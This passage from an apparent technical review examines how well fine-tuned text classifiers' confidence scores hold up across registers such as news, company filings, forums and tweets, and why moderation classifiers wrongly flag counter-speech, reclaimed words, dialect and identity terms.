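On AG News, a news topic dataset, all five models had an ECE of only 0.01, and between 92% and 97% of their predictions met this definition. One model misclassified a story about American relations with "oil-rich Venezuela" as Business instead of World.

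Bihani and Rayz conclude that better calibrated models tend to rely more on shortcuts, but their results do not show a general rule. The share of shortcut predictions on hateful tweets was about the same as on AG News, 92% to 95%, while ECE on the tweets was between 0.36 and 0.48. Some figures for two-label tasks also look odd. For example, BERT has an ECE of 0.44 and an F1 of about 0.92 on film reviews, which would mean that most of its correct answers had a confidence barely above 0.5.

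The measure also defines shortcuts broadly enough to include "President" and "Minister" for World, although Bihani and Rayz acknowledge that such words can be genuine cues. Their separate category for predictions that rely only on punctuation and function words is closer to style, and such predictions were more common for hate and irony than for news topics. They did not test the models on a new register, where "Minister" might have remained a useful cue while an exclamation mark did not. The AG News result therefore shows only that a low ECE on familiar text doesn't rule out heavy reliance on a few label-linked words, which is a narrower claim than their conclusion.

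### Checking a given classifier

A classifier does not always learn the style of the largest source in its training data. *FrenchNews-7* (Sobhy, 2026) is a collection of 87,637 articles from 13 French news outlets, sorted into seven sections, such as Sport, Politics and Economy. *Le Monde* supplied 37.8% of the articles, so a model trained on them might have learned that paper's style. To test this, Sobhy fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French relative of BERT, once on the full collection and once with *Le Monde* cut to the size of the next largest outlet. On 2,100 articles from four outlets absent from the training data, macro-F1 was 0.799 with the full share and 0.802 with the reduced one, a difference consistent with chance (p = 0.659).

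Sobhy also used integrated gradients to find the most influential words in 199 articles. These words were topical, such as "football" for Sport and "gouvernement" for Politics, and no section's top ten included a marker of a publisher. As a further check, Sobhy masked bylines and publishers' names in those articles but found only four tokens to mask, so it is unsurprising that no prediction changed.

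The difference from the Reuters detector probably comes from how the data were built. *Le Monde* covers all seven sections, so its style is little help in predicting an article's section, whereas every Reuters article in the misinformation data was true. A style can dominate a collection without becoming a shortcut if it isn't correlated with a label. The French result is encouraging for that kind of collection, but all the outlets publish news, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would perform on forum posts. Sobhy also reports no calibration figures.

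Lists of influential words can't show on their own whether a classifier relies on style. For "Gunman kills five at market", such a list would put "kills" at the top, which looks like a sensible content word for a harm classifier. Rewriting the text while keeping its correct label is a better test. The headline "Five people dead after shooting at market" is just as harmless, but the invented classifier's logit gap drops from 2 to −4 because the violent verb is gone. Restating the polite slander with an insult raises the gap from −4 to 2, though the text is no more harmful. Comparing logits is better than comparing labels because removing the insult from an insulting threat lowers the gap from 8 to 2 but leaves the answer as "harmful".

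A published version of this test found large effects, though in language models that were prompted rather than fine-tuned for the task. Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, asked three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters whether news articles were real or fake. Another language model had rewritten the fake articles in the style of CNN or the New York Times, and the real ones in the style of tabloids. Accuracy fell to between 56% and 69% of its original level, while ECE rose by 0.23 to 0.35. With the most damaging set of rewrites, accuracy was 31% to 41%, worse than guessing for every model on every data set. This suggests that style was pointing the models to the wrong answer, because text that was only harder to judge would push accuracy towards 50%.

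Neutral or objective rewrites changed ECE by between −0.03 and +0.10, whereas sensational or emotional ones raised it by 0.22 to 0.40. A single language model wrote all of these rewrites, and its sensational prose may be unusually uniform. Singh and colleagues add that sensational rewrites might harm performance on any task. They say the way to test this is to have the same models classify the same rewrites by topic, which they have not yet done.

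Anyone who runs the test on a fine-tuned classifier needs a similar control. One option is to paraphrase each text within its original register and count only the change in logits beyond what the paraphrase causes. People who don't know the original label should also confirm that the rewritten text still deserves it. Using existing parallel texts avoids some of this work. *Style or Content?* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) studies the reverse problem, in which classifiers meant to recognise style rely on content instead, and uses Bible translations to control how much content the styles share. Removing content cues made its RoBERTa-based classifiers worse when the styles had shared little content in training, and affected them less when the styles had shared a lot. For a harm detector, the equivalent would be to train a second version on data in which each register contains the same mix of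 harmful and harmless texts, then measure how far its answers differ from those of the original on the new register.

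## Calibration measured across news, filings, forums and social media

The 2024 test described earlier, in which O'Brien and colleagues turned 7,600 news stories into social media posts, comes closest to isolating style. BERT's accuracy fell from 94.4% to 88.6%, so its errors roughly doubled, from 423 to 869. The accuracy of T5-Large, which writes its label out as text and has about seven times as many parameters as BERT, fell by almost the same amount, from 94.87% to 88.99%.

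The experiment was about accuracy, but one part of it gives indirect evidence about BERT's uncertainty. O'Brien and colleagues were testing a remedy in which a language model rewrites each text before BERT classifies it. Rewriting is expensive, so they added a gate that sends a text for rewriting only if BERT's probabilities are spread widely enough across the labels. It measures the spread by entropy,

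$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

which is 0 when one label has all the probability and 1.39 when four labels share it equally. They set the threshold on news in its original style and then applied it to the posts. It flagged 3.76% of them for one method of rewriting and 1.62% for another.

These rates set a minimum on the number of errors the gate let through. At 3.76%, it flagged 286 posts. Even if BERT had misclassified all of them, the gate would still have passed 583 of BERT's 869 errors (67%) as certain enough. At 1.62%, it flagged 123 posts, so it passed at least 746 errors (86%). The true numbers are probably higher, because BERT presumably classified some of the flagged posts correctly.

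However, the gate wasn't designed to measure calibration, and the low rates have another possible cause. O'Brien and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised a score combining accuracy on news, a, with the share of texts sent for rewriting, r:

$$\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,a\,(1-r)}{\beta^2 a + (1-r)}, \qquad \beta = \tfrac{1}{500}$$

With β this small, the score nearly equals a, the accuracy on news, unless r is very close to 1, so the rule effectively picks the threshold with the highest accuracy on news. Rewriting every news story lowered BERT's accuracy slightly, to 93.5% or 93.7% depending on the method, so the rule favours a threshold that flags very few texts. In the paper's sentiment and toxicity tests, rewriting did help on texts in the training style, and the gate flagged between 51% and 67% of the unfamiliar texts.

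An error that passed the gate was not necessarily a confident error in the sense used here. A post with probabilities of 0.6 for Business and 0.4 for Sci/Tech has an entropy of 0.67, less than half the maximum, and could well have passed. The arithmetic therefore shows that a threshold chosen on one register can let through most of the errors on another, but it doesn't show how many of those errors had a confidence above 0.9.

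### Did the posts keep their topics?

The researchers prompted GPT-3.5 Turbo to write all the posts and to keep the relevant information and sentiment. In 512 cases it returned something close to the original text, or only emojis, so they tried again and also asked for humour, anger or sarcasm. They didn't enforce Twitter's length limit. Some posts may be easier to classify than real ones because their hashtags name the topic. For example, the post about a delayed Intel chip opens with #TechNews, and one about the dollar ends with hashtags that include #finance.

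Since nobody checked every post, some of BERT's new errors could come from posts whose topic changed when they were rewritten. Another result suggests that this was rare. O'Brien and colleagues also tested Stable Beluga 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, which they prompted with examples instead of fine-tuning. It scored 81.4% on the original news and 80.5% on the posts. If changed topics explained all of BERT's loss of 5.9 points, the prompted model should also have lost several points, because it would have been scored against the same wrong labels. The explicit hashtags might have hidden part of its loss, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but most of BERT's additional errors probably come from the change in writing style.

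### From Quora questions to tweets

In 2020, Desai and Durrett measured the calibration of four paraphrase detection models on Quora questions and tweets. Two were BERT and RoBERTa. The other two, Decomposable Attention and ESIM, are older networks that start from ready-made word vectors instead of a pretrained language model. All four models were trained only on Quora questions, and the figures are averages over five training runs.

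| Model | Parameters | Accuracy, Quora | Accuracy, Twitter | ECE, Quora | ECE, Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 0.4 million | 85.9% | 83.4% | 0.034 | 0.098 |
| ESIM | 4 million | 87.8% | 84.0% | 0.037 | 0.084 |
| BERT | 110 million | 90.3% | 87.6% | 0.027 | 0.085 |
| RoBERTa | 110 million | 91.1% | 86.7% | 0.023 | 0.096 |

RoBERTa was the most accurate and best calibrated of the four models on Quora, but its ECE quadrupled on Twitter. The pretrained models were still more accurate than the older ones on Twitter, but no better calibrated. A team that chose a model by its ECE on Quora would have picked the one with the second-worst calibration on tweets.

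Average confidence may also have been higher on tweets than on Quora. Because of how ECE is defined, average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE. RoBERTa's average confidence on Quora was therefore at most 0.911 + 0.023, or 0.934. On Twitter, it was 0.867 + 0.096, or 0.963, if the model was overconfident in every bin. The same calculation gives BERT at most 0.930 on Quora and, under the same assumption, 0.961 on Twitter. Desai and Durrett don't report average confidence, and underconfidence in some bins would lower the Twitter figures, but the temperatures that best fitted the tweets were close to 3, which points to overconfidence.

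It is unclear why a classifier would be more confident about tweets. One reason may be that the Twitter data uses a different definition of a paraphrase, as described earlier. If two people post the same link with unrelated remarks, a classifier trained on Quora would have good reason to answer "not a paraphrase" with high confidence, but the Twitter labels would count that answer as wrong.

### From company filings to news and tweets

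ECE doesn't always rise when the register changes, although the Quora test suggests that it does. In *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned BERT on 1,014 sentences from filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission to mark the names of people, organisations and places. They tested it on 299 other sentences from filings, 300 from financial news and 300 tweets, and repeated the training three times from different random starts.

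In this tagging task, the network classifies each word, and neighbouring words combine into a name. The confidence of a marked name is the highest label probability for each of its words, averaged over those words. Calibration compares this confidence with precision, the share of marked names that are correct. Recall is the share of names in the text that the network found.

| | Filings | Financial news | Tweets |
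|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 66.7% | 39.1% | 35.2% |
| Recall | 74.2% | 37.6% | 18.4% |
| ECE | 0.102 | 0.071 | 0.074 |
| Error-detection AUROC | 0.922 | 0.633 | 0.615 |

The tagger was slightly better calibrated on news and tweets than on filings, as measured by ECE. But its confidence was much less useful for telling errors from correct predictions, with AUROC falling from excellent on filings to poor on news and tweets.

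These results are compatible because BERT became less confident overall but lost much of its ability to tell good answers from bad. The bound used for RoBERTa shows the drop in confidence. On filings, average confidence was at least 0.667 − 0.102, or 0.565. On news it was at most 0.462, and on tweets at most 0.426. An invented example with 100 marked names in each register shows how the ranking can fail at the same time:

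| Register | Names marked | Confidence | Correct | Precision | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filings | 60 | 0.90 | 58 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Filings | 40 | 0.35 | 8 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| News | 40 | 0.60 | 21 | 0.53 | 0.08 |
| News | 60 | 0.37 | 18 | 0.30 | 0.07 |

ECE is 0.10 on filings and 0.07 on news, while AUROC is 0.91 on filings and 0.61 on news. On filings, checking the 40 lower-confidence names finds 32 of the 34 errors. On news, checking the 60 lower-confidence names finds 42 of the 61 errors, hardly more than the 37 expected in 60 names picked at random. The confidence scores on news therefore give a fair idea of how many names are wrong but are little help in finding them.

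Neither measure covers the names that the tagger missed, because a name it never marked has no confidence score. On tweets, it found fewer than one name in five. A harm detector, by contrast, scores every post, including the harmful ones it classes as harmless.

BERT's confidence may have dropped partly because it had so little training. Five passes over 1,014 sentences in batches of 16 come to about 320 updates, which limits the logit growth described earlier. A classifier trained on tens of thousands of headlines gets far more updates and might have stayed more confident on the new text. Zheng and colleagues didn't vary the amount of training, so this is a guess.

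### Confidence in generated answers

Zheng and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small generative language model, to write out the names it finds as a structured list. Such a model gives a probability for every token it writes, and there is more than one way to turn these into a confidence. They compared five:

- The whole-output score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer.
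- The token score is the ordinary mean of the same probabilities.
- The name score is the geometric mean over the tokens of the name alone.
- The type score does the same for the tokens of the type, such as "organisation".
- The agreement score is the share of five further answers, which the model samples at random, that contain the same name with the same type.

| Score | AUROC, filings | AUROC, news | AUROC, tweets | ECE, filings | ECE, news | ECE, tweets |
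|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole output | 0.839 | 0.661 | 0.626 | 0.512 | 0.593 | 0.586 |
| Token | 0.823 | 0.666 | 0.605 | 0.531 | 0.615 | 0.611 |
| Name | 0.801 | 0.690 | 0.721 | 0.362 | 0.407 | 0.370 |
| Type | 0.492 | 0.536 | 0.511 | 0.506 | 0.533 | 0.573 |
| Agreement | 0.690 | 0.671 | 0.682 | 0.116 | 0.120 | 0.100 |

The whole-output score was the best at detecting errors on filings, but on tweets it was well behind the name score. Zheng and colleagues think the list's formatting is responsible. Once the model has learned the format, it gives brackets, quotation marks and field names a probability near 1 whatever the input. Suppose an answer has 17 formatting tokens at 0.999 and three name tokens at 0.5. Its whole-output score is 0.90, and raising the name tokens to 0.9 increases the score only to 0.98. Averaging therefore hides most of the difference between a doubtful name and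 a fairly safe one. This is consistent with their results on tweets, where the average whole-output score stayed above 0.9 even for wrong answers.

The agreement score was much better calibrated than the rest. It followed accuracy well at low and middle values in all three registers. But accuracy fell in the highest-confidence bin on both news and tweets, so the names that the model gave most consistently were less reliable than some it gave less often. This drop isn't visible in the ECE on tweets, which at 0.100 was the lowest in the table. A team that automatically accepted only names with full agreement would be relying on the bin where accuracy fell.

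Zheng and colleagues found that in these errors the model had marked prominent capitalised words as people or organisations in all five samples. This is a shortcut of the kind described in the previous section, and sampling again can't correct it because it affects every sample. It therefore produces confident errors even with a score that doesn't depend on the size of any single probability.

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the three collections differ in more than register. The tweets cover general topics instead of finance, and the annotation, period and number of names per sentence also differ. The main test kept only tweets whose names all fitted the three types, which removed 2,179 of 2,807. Keeping the others and ignoring the names that didn't fit gave a similar AUROC for BERT, 0.650 instead of 0.615. ECE is unstable on about 300 sentences, so the drop from 0.102 to 0.071 is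 weak evidence that calibration improved. The fall in AUROC is much harder to dismiss because it is far larger than the variation between training runs.

### How far confidence falls on forum posts

Kong and colleagues (2020) tested whether low confidence identifies a classifier's errors on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts from internet discussion groups. They treated every prediction with confidence below a threshold as a suspected error, computed the F1 score of these suspicions, and averaged the scores over thresholds up to 0.5. BERT averaged 0.023 out of 1 on the 15 topics it had learned. Since it misclassified about 730 of the 5,833 test posts, this low score means that very few of its errors had a confidence below 0.5, even on familiar topics.

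Kong and colleagues prefer this measure to AUROC. In their example, a model has confidences of 0.90 and 0.95 on familiar texts and 0.80 and 0.85 on unfamiliar ones. Its AUROC for telling the two groups apart is 1, but only a threshold between 0.85 and 0.90 separates them, and nobody would know to choose it without seeing both groups. Zheng and colleagues' tagger has the opposite problem, with fairly sensible average confidence but a poor ranking.

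Qadeer, Chau and colleagues (2021), in *Examining Trends in Out-of-Domain Confidence*, compared BERT's average confidence with its accuracy. They fine-tuned BERT on every second topic of 20 Newsgroups and tested it on the remaining ones, giving each new topic the label of its neighbour in the list. Confidence fell from 0.962 to 0.873, while accuracy fell from 89.6% to 7.4%. The accuracy figure needs careful interpretation because neighbouring topics can have little in common and guessing among ten labels would score 10%. The confidence figure is more informative because it shows that BERT remained confident on posts about subjects it had never learned.

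Qadeer and colleagues then replaced more and more words in the familiar posts with random ones until average confidence dropped to the same 0.873. Accuracy on the scrambled posts was still 58.5%. A moderation team that sees its classifier's average confidence fall from 0.96 to 0.87 can therefore suspect that something has changed, but can't tell from the drop how many errors to expect.

The tests of an LSTM, an older kind of network, are closer to a change of style. The LSTM was trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested on a related collection that covers several kinds of text. Accuracy fell from 78.1% to 50.9%, while average confidence fell only about a third as much, from 88.4% to 79.2%. The gap between them therefore grew from 10 to 28 percentage points.

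### Does pretraining protect calibration?

Two studies from 2020 fine-tuned BERT and measured expected calibration error (ECE). Desai and Durrett concluded that pretrained models are generally more accurate and better calibrated than older networks, while Kong and colleagues concluded that fine-tuned language models can be even more miscalibrated than the image networks Guo and colleagues studied.

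The two studies' results differ even on familiar text. BERT's ECE was between 0.025 and 0.027 on Desai and Durrett's three tasks, but between 0.067 and 0.116 on the six sets of topic labels that Kong and colleagues used. Harder tasks could explain only some of this difference, because ECE differed even where accuracy was the same. BERT's accuracy was 79.4% both on Desai and Durrett's task of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, where its ECE was 0.025, and on Kong and colleagues' task of sorting scientific articles into 134 fields, where its ECE was 0.067.

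Kong and colleagues blame a shortage of labelled text, which is a likelier explanation. They trained on between 7,000 and 23,000 texts, with up to ten passes over most of the sets, whereas the Quora collection alone has more than 300,000 question pairs. If they are right, pretraining tends to help calibration when labels are plentiful, and the size of the network hurts it when labels are scarce. The results of both papers fit this explanation, but neither paper varies the amount of training data while keeping the task fixed, as a proper test would require.

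On unfamiliar text, the two papers don't really contradict each other. Kong and colleagues' unfamiliar texts had topics outside BERT's labels, whereas Desai and Durrett tested three changes in which a correct answer was always available:

| Change | ECE before and after, ESIM | ECE before and after, BERT | ECE before and after, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another, in new kinds of text | 0.013 to 0.128 | 0.025 to 0.070 | 0.019 to 0.036 |
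| Paraphrases, from Quora to Twitter | 0.037 to 0.084 | 0.027 to 0.085 | 0.023 to 0.096 |
| Plausible continuations, with harder wrong options | 0.070 to 0.196 | 0.025 to 0.126 | 0.018 to 0.119 |

The evidence that pretraining protects calibration comes from the first and last rows. In the first, better accuracy does not fully explain the protection. ESIM lost 27 points of accuracy and its ECE rose by 0.115, while RoBERTa lost 12 points and its ECE rose by only 0.017. In the last row, the new examples are designed to be difficult for pretrained models, and the change has little to do with register. The move to Twitter is the clearest change of register of the three, and pretraining gave no protection there.

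Mohta and Raffel (2021), in *The Impact of Domain Shift on the Calibration of Fine-Tuned Models*, found that pretraining improves calibration less when the pretraining text differs from the fine-tuning text. This mismatch is separate from the one between training and deployment, and a classifier can suffer from both. BERT was pretrained on books and Wikipedia, so a harm detector made by fine-tuning it on forum slang may already have lost some of the benefit before it is used on a new platform. The Quora test can't confirm this, because its models were fine-tuned on questions in fairly ordinary prose and the mismatch came after fine-tuning.

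More recent work on generative models also suggests that much of the overconfidence comes from training after pretraining. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares six models before and after instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a language model to follow requests. On average, the tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% and ECE by 13.1%. Using the chat format, as people normally do with these models, added another 2.74% to ECE. Instruction tuning is very different from fitting a classifier to labelled headlines, but both can make a model more accurate and more overconfident at the same time.

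### Model size

Larger models don't consistently do better in these tests. T5-Large and BERT lost the same amount of accuracy on the rewritten news. BERT and RoBERTa have the same number of parameters, so size can't explain the differences between them. Desai and Durrett attribute RoBERTa's better calibration on familiar text to its more extensive pretraining.

Zheng and colleagues made the most direct comparison of model sizes by training the 0.5-billion and 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 in the same way. The larger model was much more accurate, with an F1 of 47.7% on tweets compared with 26.7%. Its name score was also better calibrated on news, with an ECE of 0.227 compared with 0.407. On tweets, however, ECE was almost the same (0.358 and 0.370), and the AUROC of the name score was lower, at 0.638 compared with 0.721. They trained the larger model only once, so the differences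 on tweets could be due to chance. If they hold up, a larger model would make fewer errors on tweets, but its confidence would be less useful for finding the remaining errors.

### Newer measurements

Few studies from 2025 or 2026 measure the calibration of recent fine-tuned encoders across registers, but several come close. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) varied how often each label occurs without changing the texts within each label. They compared DeBERTa-v3-large, a newer encoder than BERT and RoBERTa, with Jev, a commercial model that takes a question with a list of options and returns a probability for each. Across 2,000 simulated changes in label frequency, Jev's ECE grew on average by at most one percentage point more than DeBERTa's on any of the five data sets. Changing label frequency therefore seems an unpromising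 way to tell a robust classifier from a fragile one, though Iqbal and colleagues say their results don't cover changes in the texts themselves.

In *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026) used ten collections of social media text that differ in nearly every respect. They include tweets, Reddit posts, Facebook posts and online comments in five languages, with different labelling rules. Piccolo and colleagues fine-tuned two multilingual encoders to recognise four emotions and compared them with models that had no training on the task. The three best untrained models came within about one point of macro-F1 of an encoder fine-tuned on the same collection, and beat encoders fine-tuned on another collection by 8 to 15 points. Social media is evidently too broad to treat as one register, and a classifier fine-tuned on tweets may not be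 safe to use on Reddit posts.

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found a milder version of the ranking problem in medical question answering. It trains linear probes, small classifiers that use a language model's internal vectors, to predict whether the model's answer is correct. The probes were trained on textbook-style questions, and their AUROC was 0.095 lower on average in three other registers. That is about a third of what Zheng and colleagues' tagger lost between filings and news. A probe resembles the last layer of a fine-tuned classifier, but the language model beneath it stays unchanged, so we can't tell from this comparison whether fine-tuning the whole network makes the loss worse.

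The simplest test of surface style is to capitalize the text, which leaves the words unchanged. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) does this to four sets of texts and measures a model that, like Jev, returns a probability for each option. Accuracy fell from 68% to 50%, and macro-averaged ECE rose from 0.170 to 0.260. For a fine-tuned model, ECE rose from 0.056 to 0.202, so here too, good calibration on the ordinary texts did not carry over to the restyled ones. Capitalizing a text can't add invented details, as rewriting the news could, and it seldom changes the correct answer.

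How much capitals matter depends on the tokenizer, the step that cuts a text into tokens. Many tokenizers give "market" and "MARKET" different tokens, and the capitalised form is usually rarer in training. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned an uncased BERT, which converts all text to lower case first. It would give a post the same probabilities whether or not it was written in capitals, though the hashtags and slang would still reach the classifier.

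## Harmless text flagged as harmful

The simplest rule a platform can use to delete posts automatically is a fixed threshold, such as deleting every post that the classifier gives at least a 0.9 probability of being harmful. A harmless post above that threshold is both a false alarm and a confident error, and the platform deletes it before any moderator sees it.

Most posts are harmless, so even a low rate of false alarms can produce more wrong deletions than right ones. Suppose 1% of 100,000 posts are harmful. In the training register, 80% of the harmful posts (800) and 0.5% of the harmless ones (495) score above the threshold. In a new register, the figures are 50% (500) and 3% (2,970).

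| Register | Harmful posts deleted | Harmless posts deleted | Share of deletions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 800 of 1,000 | 495 of 99,000 | 62% |
| New | 500 of 1,000 | 2,970 of 99,000 | 14% |

The classifier assigns a confidence of at least 0.9 to every post that is deleted. Among deleted posts, its average confidence therefore exceeds its accuracy by at least 0.28 for text in the training style and at least 0.76 for text in the new style.

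A larger share of harmful posts in the training data could explain the overconfidence in the training register. On a test set where half the posts are harmful, the same rates would make 99.4% of deletions correct before the change of register and 94.3% after it. A team that tested only on balanced sets would see this tolerable drop, even though six in seven deletions on the live platform were wrong.

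A small change in scores can cause this. If the logit gaps of harmless posts follow a bell curve, the top 0.5% begins 2.58 standard deviations above the average and the top 3% begins at 1.88. False alarms therefore increase sixfold if the gaps of harmless posts rise by only 0.7 standard deviations. The team could raise the threshold by the same amount, which would bring wrong deletions back to 495. But if the gaps of harmful posts have the same spread, the team would then catch only about 244 of those posts, and 33% of deletions would be right.

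### News reports of violence

The hypothetical classifier described earlier gave "Gunman kills five at market" a 0.88 probability of being harmful because of its violent verb. Commercial systems also flag many news articles. *Advancing Content Moderation* (2024) reports that OpenAI's moderation model, which scores text for several kinds of harm, flagged 38% of CNN articles and 49% of Fox News articles as violence. GPT-4o, a general language model, flagged 25% of the Fox News articles.

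Some of the flags counted in these rates may be correct, since some of the articles may describe violence graphically. "Violence" may also be a fair label for an article about a war, in which case the harm comes when a platform deletes everything with that flag. However, in its description of the service, OpenAI distinguishes extremely graphic violence from neutral depictions in context, which it does not treat as undesired. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) gives examples of flags that seem to fail this standard, including one on a biographical passage about the car accident that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter. Violence was the most frequent reason for a flag in that study, accounting for 81.5% of the flagged content. Neither figure measures how far the scores were above the threshold, so they are evidence of frequent flags but not of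 high confidence.

### Quoted abuse and counter-speech

People who object to abuse often repeat the abusive words, mentioning them rather than using them. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested this on pairs of statements, one hateful or misleading and the other a reply that challenges it. One reply reads, "The claim that the vaccine is an experimental gene therapy is inaccurate." Across 1,826 pairs, the longest run of words shared by a reply and its target averaged 3.4 words. Online writers often leave out the quotation marks that would show the words are someone else's.

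Four of the systems they tested for hate speech gave these results:

| System | Hateful statements flagged | Counter-speech flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen HateBERT, a fine-tuned classifier | 22% | 24% |
| Perspective, a toxicity-scoring service | 63% | 20% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned for hate speech | 73% | 18% |
| GPT-4, prompted | 80% | 9% |

The margins of error are between 5 and 10 percentage points. ToxiGen HateBERT flagged the replies about as often as the hate they answered, so its label didn't help tell the two apart. A RoBERTa model fine-tuned to detect fake news flagged 98% of replies to misinformation and 95% of the misinformation itself. Since it flagged nearly everything, quotation may not be why it flagged the replies.

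A separate task gives better evidence that quotation matters. The prompted models had to decide whether a text used the problematic language or only mentioned it. GPT-4 flagged 15.8% of the replies it had misjudged on this task, but only 4.5% of those it had judged correctly. This difference is consistent with missed quotation causing false alarms, although the same texts could simply be harder in both tasks.

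Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck*, a test suite that includes counter-speech. They drew up 29 kinds of test from earlier research and interviews with civil society groups, wrote short cases for each, and had annotators check them. Many harmless cases share their vocabulary with hateful ones, so a classifier that relies on individual words will wrongly flag them as hateful. The suite exposed serious weaknesses in fine-tuned and commercial systems of the time.

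In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) ran the 3,728 English cases through four recent language models in September 2026, prompting them without further training. All four had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracies on hateful and harmless cases) of at least 0.95. But one, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, flagged 27 (16%) of the 173 cases that quote hate speech to challenge it. Its explanations often described the text as quoting someone but still treated the quoted words as objectionable.

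Wang and Song also asked each model to state a confidence between 0 and 1. MiniMax gave a confidence of at least 0.9 for 84% of its errors on the suite, so a team that sent only MiniMax's low-confidence answers to moderators would leave most of the model's errors uncorrected. Its error-detection AUROC was 0.778, compared with 0.925 for GLM-5.3-Flash, another of the four models. These figures combine false alarms and misses across all kinds of test, so they don't give the confidence of the 27 errors on quotations. A confidence that a model states in its answer is also different from the softmax probability of a fine-tuned classifier.

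### Reclaimed words

Members of a group sometimes use a slur against that group as a friendly form of address. The slur can mislead a classifier because in many training collections it is an extremely reliable sign of toxicity. In the Twitter data that Lu and colleagues used, annotators had marked 541 of the 558 tweets containing one particular slur of this kind as toxic, which left only 17 harmless examples for a classifier to learn from.

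After fine-tuning on this collection, RoBERTa-large flagged 85.7% of the harmless test tweets that contained an offensive term for a group. There were probably only 14 such tweets, of which the model got 12 wrong, since the percentages in this test are mostly multiples of one fourteenth. Lu and colleagues' remedy estimates how much a list of suspect words contributes to the score without any context, then subtracts it. This reduced false alarms from 10.2% to 3.8% on tweets with neutral identity terms, but only from 85.7% to 78.6% on those with offensive terms, which would be one tweet fewer.

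The 2026 results suggest that reclaimed words still cause errors in much newer models. GLM-5.3-Flash flagged 10.4% of HateCheck's harmless statements about Black people, compared with at most 3.6% for any other group. To see whether the group itself was responsible, Wang and Song looked only at the 421 sentence templates that are identical for all seven groups. The excess for Black people shrank to 3.6 percentage points, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.8. Of the model's 13 false alarms about Black people, 8 involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups.

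Such tests also cover few languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the suite to ten languages but drops reclaimed slurs, because most of those languages have no direct equivalents. I know of no measurements of how confident fine-tuned classifiers are when they make this kind of error.

### Dialect

Dialect can mislead a classifier through grammar and spelling, without any single misleading word. For example, "She at the library studying" differs from "She is at the library studying" only in leaving out "is", which is a regular feature of African American English. If annotators marked tweets in this dialect as offensive more often than others, its grammar and spelling become evidence for the "offensive" label.

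In 2019, Sap and colleagues found such a correlation in widely used hate-speech collections. Models trained on those collections were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive, according to the summary in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). Also in 2019, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five collections of tweets and found that all of them predicted abuse at substantially higher rates for tweets in the dialect.

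Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested toxic-bert, a BERT model fine-tuned on online comments, on 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in Standard American English. The average toxicity score was 0.279 for the first set and 0.148 for the second. The average score for "identity hate" was nearly nine times as high for the first set, 0.046 compared with 0.005. At almost every threshold, the classifier flagged more of the tweets in African American English. Both sets are tweets, so the move from comments to Twitter can't explain the difference between them.

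The difference in scores could, however, come from what the tweets are about. Ghimire treats all 20,000 tweets as harmless, although he acknowledges that some may not be, and another model assigned their dialects. If one set contained more insults, its scores should be higher. The test therefore can't show how much of the difference is overconfidence without knowing how many tweets in each set were toxic.

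Ghimire argues that the model associates the dialect with other unusual features, such as profanity, because the dialect is rare in the training data. Rarity alone doesn't explain why the errors lean towards "toxic". As shown earlier, training leaves the weights unchanged along directions that no training text uses, and those weights are as likely to favour one label as the other. Sap and colleagues found a correlation between the dialect and the labels, which would explain the lean towards "toxic".

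### Mentions of identity groups

Identity terms such as "gay", "Muslim" and "black" can also mislead classifiers, even when used neutrally. In Lu and colleagues' data, 76% of the tweets containing "black" were toxic, about twice the share in the whole collection. Dixon and colleagues had already shown in 2018 that classifiers wrongly treat identity terms as signs of toxicity when those terms are disproportionately common in abusive training examples. They proposed measuring the effect with artificial sentences that differ only in the identity term.

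In Ghimire's teaching tool, toxic-bert gave "That Christian guy is pointing a gun at that lady" a toxicity score of 0.68. Replacing "Christian" with "Muslim" raised the score to 0.90, so a threshold of 0.7 would flag only the second sentence. That one-word change increased the log-odds of "toxic" by about 1.4. Ghimire chose this single example to make a point, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

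The largest source of real examples is Civil Comments, a collection of about 1.8 million reader comments on news articles. In 2020, researchers made a benchmark from 450,000 of these comments, each rated for toxicity by at least ten people. A standard DistilBERT model classified 92.2% of the test comments correctly, but only 56.0% in the group where it did worst. Its weakness was mostly failing to flag toxic comments, although this result is often cited as evidence of bias against identity terms. For example, it caught only 57.4% of toxic comments that mention religions other than Christianity and Islam.

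False alarms were more prominent in a second version, which the researchers trained to balance its losses on toxic and harmless comments. It flagged 28% of harmless comments that mention Black people, 27% of those that mention white people and 24% of those that mention LGBTQ people, but only 7% of those that mention Christians. These error rates also show that the trade-off between false alarms and misses depends heavily on how the model is trained.

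### Confidence and abstention on Civil Comments

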